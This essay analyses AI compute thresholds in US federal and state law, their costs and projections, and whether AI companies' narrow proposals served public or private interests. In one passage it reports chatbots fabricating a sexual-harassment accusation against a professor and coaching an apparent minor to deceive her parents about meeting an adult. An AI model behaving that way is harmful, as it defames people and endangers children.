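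A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a leading model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5, at 1.3×10^27 operations. This guess is plausible, and it would put Anthropic's model at 13 times the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI and Google have very likely passed that threshold too. It is a bit absurd that the public still can't say with any confidence how many models exceed the best-known threshold, three years after governments started counting operations.

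### Who could afford the runs?

In March 2024, Clark estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million and one of 10^25 about $10.4 million. Clark assumed H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their rated speed and using 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips as the more common 16-bit arithmetic. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic would have paid roughly double.

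The estimate has remained fairly accurate. At Clark's price, Grok 4's 5×10^26 operations would cost $520 million, and Epoch AI estimates the actual cost at around $500 million.

Clark thought that many companies had spent more than $10 million on a single run, and guessed that Mistral had done so with its new Mistral Large model. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

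The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers. Seven were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu were Chinese, and the other two were Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Clark had a point, since twelve is more than the handful of companies usually called frontier developers, but it is still a small number and none of them was a tiny start-up.

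Mistral 7B was far below the compute threshold for the upper tier in the EU agreement of December 2023. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that training Mistral Large took 1.1×10^25 operations. If that is right, Mistral's first model above the threshold came less than three months after the agreement.

The $10 million price also shows which developers the American threshold exempted. Companies that could afford a training run of 10^25 operations but not one of 10^26 would have been covered only by the EU threshold. The same would have been true of Meta for Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta could easily have paid for a run ten times larger.

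### Cheaper computing brings more models in

A fixed number of operations gets easier to reach every year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the main projection has the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6 times a year until 2030. Spending on hardware grows about 3 times a year. Better chips and longer runs supply the remaining factor of about 1.5. If all of that came from cheaper operations, the price of a 10^26 run would fall from Clark's $104 million to

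$104 million ÷ 1.5^3 ≈ $31 million

by March 2027. The real fall is probably smaller, because a longer run also costs more in rent.

For now, more models exceed the compute threshold mainly because the richest developers keep spending more, and partly because chips are getting cheaper. As a result, these developers' ordinary models exceed a threshold that once covered only their most ambitious ones.

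Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Its main projection for 2030 is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. One company may account for many of these models. The counts also treat a model and its later variants as one, so regulators could have more products to look at.

In the same projection, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of each year's largest training run would cover only 11 models released in 2030. If governments instead set the threshold at a fixed amount of compute, they will have to raise it repeatedly to keep covering about a dozen models a year.

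In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls the cost of covering too many models "a compliance tax" on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk. This is a fair objection to audits and compulsory tests, but a weaker one to notification requirements, which the 10^26 threshold was originally set for.

### Better training lets capable models out

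Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and the biggest recent reductions came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them to do this in post-training, the stage after the main training run.

According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods that could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI could get overall performance similar to GPT-4.5's by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of about $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

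A roughly tenfold saving in compute would reduce a training run of 2×10^26 operations to a little over 2×10^25. The developer would then fall outside the American definition but remain within the European one, with a model that is just as good. The saving is a rough estimate and depends on the test, but it is as large as the gap between the two thresholds.

GPT-5 topped Epoch AI's index of general capability when it came out in August 2025, though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. It is hard to say whether either model passed 10^26 operations, because Epoch AI's figures conflict. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, but $200 million of pre-training would buy about 1.9×10^26 operations at Clark's price.

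Epoch AI expected this saving in compute to be partly temporary. Post-training started from a very small base but was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the compute budget. Further progress would then require larger runs again. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Other ways around the threshold look more permanent. Maldonado lists several methods of making a small model from a large one, including distillation, in which a developer trains the small model on the large one's outputs. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model if the large model wrote its training data, and no formula settles this. Reasoning models also use much of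 their compute when answering questions, and training compute doesn't include that.

Raising the compute threshold excludes the unremarkable large models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and excluded Llama 3.1 405B, even though both were open-weight models less capable than the best of their time.

### The number in state law

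Biden's order is gone, but 10^26 has survived in state law.

| Law | Compute threshold | Financial threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | More than $100 million in computing costs for the model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heaviest duties | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Similar, but also covering distilled models | More than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Signed in December 2025, then replaced |
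| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for large developers | Signed in March 2026, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heaviest duties | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027 |

Anthropic offered this compute threshold as a stopgap in 2023. By the time Illinois adopted it, the company had instead proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 with a financial threshold.

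Senator Wiener defended SB 1047's threshold in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. ABC News quotes Wiener as saying that the threshold would exempt many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", because people had already tested existing models for dangerous capabilities. That reasoning applies to models that existed in 2024, but the bill would also have exempted later models trained with less than 10^26 operations, which nobody had tested and which developers could train far more efficiently.

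Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the threshold by asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, accepted that such thresholds were imprecise but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Horowitz's objection applies less to SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish information and covers only general-purpose models.

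SB 1047's second condition was that a model cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this figure was part of the definition and that only new legislation could change it. In 2024 the condition added little, since a training run of 10^26 operations cost about that much anyway. But as computing got cheaper, a start-up might have reached 10^26 operations for $50 million and stayed exempt. The condition would have offset the effect of cheaper chips, though it would not have addressed more efficient models.

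SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as they narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The final text, in AGORA's copy, also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Developers below $500 million that pass 10^26 operations must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but they don't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

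California's compute count includes fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, which matter more as post-training grows. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. The law requires it to keep "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier, and to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and an outsider can check. Those requirements favour a numerical threshold, probably one that rises over time. In the same law, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

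New York's original RAISE Act was wider, identifying large developers by their spending on computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Maldonado notes that it also covered distilled models, which would have closed one of the gaps left by counting operations alone. The governor's negotiated amendments, dated 27 March 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed both features. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that accredited universities doing academic research are fully exempt.

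Illinois copied California's definitions but not all of its duties. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber passed requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. It also bars them, from January 2027, from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in 2023, though it registers companies rather than training runs. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that many of the duties in the signed law begin only in 2028.

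None of the three current or forthcoming laws would cover a new model like DeepSeek-V3, however capable, if its developer kept training compute below 10^26 operations.

### Classified tests in the June 2026 order

The federal order of June 2026, under which the Trump administration reviews new models, defines covered models by classified tests of cyber capability. Altman told Senator Ossoff he preferred this kind of capability threshold, and Microsoft expected it to replace compute thresholds. It can cover efficient models trained with fewer operations and exclude very large models that are harmless.

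The definition could also exclude a model that was very good at helping someone design a pathogen but poor at hacking. The biological threshold in Biden's order was crude, but it did apply to some models of that kind.

As with any capability threshold, a developer can't be sure whether the June order covers its model until the model is finished and can be tested. Outsiders can use a model's published size to estimate whether its training compute passed 10^26 operations, but the results of the order's classified test are secret, so the table of nine models can't include a column for the order.

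## Whether the narrow scope served the companies or the public

In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations exempted both small developers and the leading companies' own products. People who accuse the companies of regulatory capture have complained about the treatment of both groups, sometimes together. In May 2023, Senator Welch asked the witnesses how a new AI agency might do harm. According to Hendrix's transcript, Gary Marcus answered that it could be "more like greenwashing", where "nothing really happens" and "we just keep out the little players".

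A rule can be criticized for burdening small companies so heavily that it keeps them out of the market, or for requiring so little of large companies that nothing changes. These criticisms need different evidence, and a higher compute threshold weakens the first but strengthens the second.

### Did the companies want to keep rivals out?

The charge has four steps:

- Licences, audits and tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more.
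- OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences, and Anthropic for audits and compulsory tests.
- Those duties would fall on start-ups and open-weight developers.
- The companies asked for them at least partly for that reason.

This is what most people in AI policy mean by regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to block newcomers. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies that made the accusation in 2023, because it seemed to serve their own interests. Their examples include statements by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Meta published open-weight models, Hugging Face hosted them and a16z invested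 in start-ups, so each had something to gain from the accusation, though it may still have been right.

Ben Horowitz of a16z said on a podcast in 2024 that limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" came from a mistaken belief that only a handful of big companies would ever make the most capable models. According to ABC News, he said lawmakers thought they could put "flaming hoops" in front of those companies and the companies would jump through them. a16z also complained that California's SB 1047 would make developers certify before training that a model would not enable hazardous capabilities, and that misleading the new agency could mean jail for perjury. That is a reasonable worry for a small company, because developers can't test a model before they train it.

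But a high threshold exempts small companies, because a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024. Altman had told the senators that the burden should fall on the leading companies.

Critics can answer that a narrow scope can be widened later. The Commerce Department could have lowered the executive order's threshold without asking Congress, and an agency that licenses five companies may later want to license fifty. In the three years since, however, the states that adopted the 10^26 threshold have kept it and added revenue thresholds that further protect small firms. No state or federal law has created the licensing agency that Altman wanted, so there has been no licensing to expand.

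The exemption is much less help to the many start-ups that build on open-weight models published by others instead of training their own large models. If a rule persuades Meta to keep its next model private, those start-ups can't build on it, even though the rule never applies to them. a16z claimed that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li likewise thought the bill would hurt smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants". But Fortune (2024) also listed various AI start-ups among the bill's supporters, along with a co-founder of the software company Notion.

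The charge that the narrow scope served the companies is weak with respect to start-ups that train their own models, but stronger for open weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed and stood to gain from rules that a downloadable model can't satisfy.

### Did they want to spare the products already on sale?

This charge also has four steps, and only the last concerns motive:

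- Models on sale in 2023 were already doing harm, or could do so.
- The companies proposed definitions that left these models out.
- Existing law did not deal with the harm well enough.
- The companies wanted their products left alone.

Christina Montgomery of IBM answered Welch's question after Marcus. She worried about "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", giving election misinformation as an example. IBM had its own reasons to focus on current harms. Montgomery told the senators that IBM was not a consumer company, and the embarrassing chatbots were mostly other companies' products.

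Marcus had described two other failures that morning, neither of which requires a model trained with 10^26 operations. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Another had told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told ABC News that some models will have a "drastically larger impact on society" than others because so many people use them, and he thought these should meet a higher standard. A compute threshold does not measure how many people use a model.

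One defence of the narrow scope is that people had already tested the existing models for dangerous capabilities. Senator Wiener made this argument for SB 1047 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

That answer is decent for weapons and cyberattacks, but it has little to do with invented harassment claims, because a model that can't help a terrorist can still produce false claims about a professor. Tests before release also can't cover everything people later build on a model. Marcus told the senators that OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT about a month after GPT-4, that outsiders soon made AutoGPT, a program that gave such models access to the internet and source code, and that this frightened him.

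Another defence is that other laws still applied. Montgomery said that existing regulators had been clear that they could act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed. Senator Graham asked Altman whether someone harmed by OpenAI's product could sue the company, and Altman said the question was beyond his expertise. Existing law covered ChatGPT in some respects, but the hearing didn't establish how far.

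Supporters of compute thresholds mostly wanted other laws to deal with everyday harms, which is sensible as long as legislators pass those laws. The charge of self-interest is therefore strongest against a company that asked for a narrow frontier rule while resisting rules on uses. OpenAI comes closest to that description. In 2023 it told the US government that existing and sector-specific rules should govern its current products, a year after it lobbied in Brussels to keep those products out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

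### A higher threshold trades one charge for the other

In this hypothetical, the White House considered three thresholds in October 2023. Llama 2 70B represents open-weight rivals, and GPT-4 represents the leading developers' products.

| Threshold | Llama 2 70B (8.4×10^23) | GPT-4 (roughly 2.1×10^25) | Charge that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Covered | Covered | Keeping rivals out |
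| 10^25 | Not covered | Probably covered | Neither, at first |
| 10^26 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Sparing products on sale |

When a company points out that its preferred threshold would exempt small developers, it answers the charge that it wants regulation to burden smaller competitors. But the same threshold may also exempt the company's own products, which lends support to the charge that it wants to avoid regulation itself.

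A threshold of 10^25 (the middle row) would have exempted Llama 2 and nearly every start-up while probably covering GPT-4. Concern for small companies therefore explains why Anthropic didn't suggest 10^23 in 2023, but not why the company suggested 10^26 instead of 10^25. That choice needs another justification, such as a belief that GPT-4 was harmless or a wish to allow for growth. A 10^25 threshold would also have exempted fewer rivals as their training runs grew.

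A company that wanted both benefits would do better with a grandfather clause, which exempts named models already on sale but covers equally powerful new ones. None of the six companies openly asked for such a clause, though OpenAI's licensing formula could have worked like one if regulators had left GPT-4 on the market without accepting it as safe.

### The public-interest case for a short list

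There are good reasons, unrelated to the companies' profits, to regulate only a few models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that dangerous new abilities will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently been trained with the most compute. A government that watches those models gets a warning before the same abilities become cheap to develop. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify compute, so the government needn't simply trust the developer.

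Governments are also short of people who understand the technology. Senator Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". Imagine an agency with 40 evaluators, where a thorough review takes four of them three months. It can complete

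(40 ÷ 4) × 4 = 40 reviews a year.

A regulator with the capacity to examine each of 20 covered models twice a year could examine each of 400 only about once a decade, or it could approve most of them with little or no review.

The right scope also depends on what a rule requires of developers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes the executive order as basically a way to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta "talk to the federal government", and considers compute thresholds fine for that temporary purpose. It is much more doubtful about using them for rules that impose real costs, partly because developers may learn to split training between distant sites.

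All this supports a short list, but that list could still have included GPT-4. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of 2023 and the only model known to be above 10^25 operations when Biden signed the order. Lowering the order's threshold to 10^25 would have added roughly one report. That report would have been useful for an early-warning system, because officials need to know what current models can do to notice when the next ones do more.

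### Hooker's case against the numbers

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker pointed out that neither the White House nor the EU had justified its choice of number. Since no deployed model met the American threshold, Hooker classed it as precautionary policy, aimed at possible future dangers rather than present ones.

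Some harms do grow with model size. Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text and were more likely to memorise and leak rare pieces of their training data. But these effects appear in models far below 10^25 operations, which neither threshold covers. This is good support for the charge that the narrow scope spared existing products, and Hooker's argument doesn't depend on accusing anyone of regulatory capture.

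Hooker also showed that small models were overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best small model at the time. In one example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to compute thresholds, because they measure size by parameters. Compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the usual formula, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on

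176 ÷ 8 = 22 times as much data.

Developers of small models had been training on far more data per parameter, so some of the improvement that seemed independent of compute came from using compute differently. Better data and methods also helped, so compute does not explain all of the improvement.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures of risk. A percentile would keep the list of regulated models short without exempting the current leaders, which would answer both capture charges fairly well. But it is hard to decide what counts as a model. If hobbyists publish another thousand small variants, the top 1% grows by ten models even though nothing has become more dangerous.

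Hooker's employer, Cohere, was a smaller developer, and it based its primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on the essay. Two of the small models that perform well in the essay, Aya 23 and Command R, were Cohere's own. Cohere couldn't outspend OpenAI, so it had an obvious reason to like the message that size matters less than people think. But the American threshold didn't apply to any of Cohere's released models, so the company had no immediate burden to escape. Hooker's complaint that governments were neglecting the risks of deployed models also applied equally to Cohere's models.

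### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues tried to find out how AI companies were influencing American policy and what regulatory capture would look like. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

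In the interview study, a policy counts as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. The definition is useful but hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven.

Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so protecting them from competition was not a current goal. The other said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The third, from a European think tank, described companies trying to raise the EU's compute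 threshold to narrow its definition of advanced models, which is almost exactly the second charge, but about EU rules.

The experts also described how influence works:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
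| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting matters most for the 2023 definitions. One interviewee thought voluntary measures such as the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A company that gets officials to ask "which future models should we worry about?" has already benefited considerably, whatever compute threshold they choose. Another interviewee cited OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 as an example of controlling information.

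Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion while the debate is still going on. Their sample was small and not random, and the study recorded experts' beliefs rather than companies' actions. RAND, which had helped the White House draft the executive order, funded the study and employed its lead author as a fellow. RAND's role in the drafting makes it a less than ideal sponsor for research into who influenced the order, although nothing in the results looks slanted in the order's favor.

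Academic critics have since gone further. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) treat the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and the most common justification they found was that regulation stifles innovation. Their criticism, too, is mostly that there is too little regulation.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

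The charge that developers wanted to keep rivals out has nonetheless had louder supporters. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, replied that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". Greylock had invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

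SB 53, which Anthropic supported, had become law in California the month before, but its revenue threshold made it a poor example of a burden on start-ups.

Sacks's objections also went beyond regulatory capture. In May 2026 the White House planned an order under which companies could voluntarily share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, with no licences or penalties. A voluntary scheme for advanced models could hardly drive a small competitor out of business. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after Sacks objected by phone. President Trump's stated reason for the cancellation was the race with China.

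Sacks had a better case on open weights. In July he argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He pointed out that the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Exempting Cursor from a rule would do little to help it if the rule removed the model it had built on.

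Amodei replied on 15 August 2026, after another attack on Sacks's podcast. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the post and Sacks's answer. Sacks predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, like the queues at an American driver licensing office. He said Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

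Amodei is right about the smallest companies, but less clearly right about medium-sized ones. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, 130 times the $500 million threshold in its own proposal. If compliance cost every covered developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold. The $20 million is a guess, and a bigger developer would probably spend more, but the gap is large enough that the complaint about unequal burdens still holds for medium-sized companies.

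He also supported testing open-weight models before release as they approach the frontier, according to The Code's copy of the post. Nobody can fix or recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an open developer would have more to prove before release. Stricter treatment therefore has a sound safety reason, but it also burdens Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation. Kahn mostly agreed with him. He wrote that big restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison makes the AI industry look a little more open to newcomers than it is, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier AI company.

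The accusers may also be inconsistent. When the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Masnick (2026) pointed out that investors who had warned of Biden shutting down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing it.

### Telling self-interest from sincere belief

If a company sincerely believes that GPT-4 is safe but that its successors may not be, it will ask for rules on future models only. A company that merely wants to protect its current sales will ask for the same thing, so an observer can't tell from the proposal alone which motive is behind it.

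The two motives can also coexist. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. People who think large models are dangerous go to work at companies that build them, and then find it easy to believe that the sensible rule is one their employer can accept. Capture as Wei and colleagues define it doesn't require a motive, so motive matters mainly for deciding how far to trust the companies' next suggestion.

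Better evidence would be behaviour that one motive predicts and the other doesn't, such as how a company acts when its own models reach the threshold. By May 2025 OpenAI was selling models more capable than GPT-4, for which its 2023 proposal would have required a licence, and Altman told the Senate that vetting models before release would be disastrous. Self-interest would predict this change of position. A sincere believer might also have changed his mind, perhaps because the newer models had turned out fairly safe or because competition from China worried him more, but one would expect him to explain what he had learned. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for stricter rules as its models became more powerful. That counts in its favour, though less than it would if the company had still been small enough for the rules to hurt it.

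Companies' private statements would also help show whether the narrow scope served them or the public. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's internal 2023 memo is a counterexample, since it supported licences before anyone outside the company had seen it. But OpenAI wrote the memo after meeting White House officials and may have expected to show it to them.

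The most useful documents would be the companies' own risk assessments from spring 2023. If OpenAI's staff had privately concluded that GPT-4 gave meaningful help with weapons, asking to exempt it would be very hard to defend. If they had found no such help but expected it from the next model, an honest adviser would have recommended a threshold just above GPT-4.
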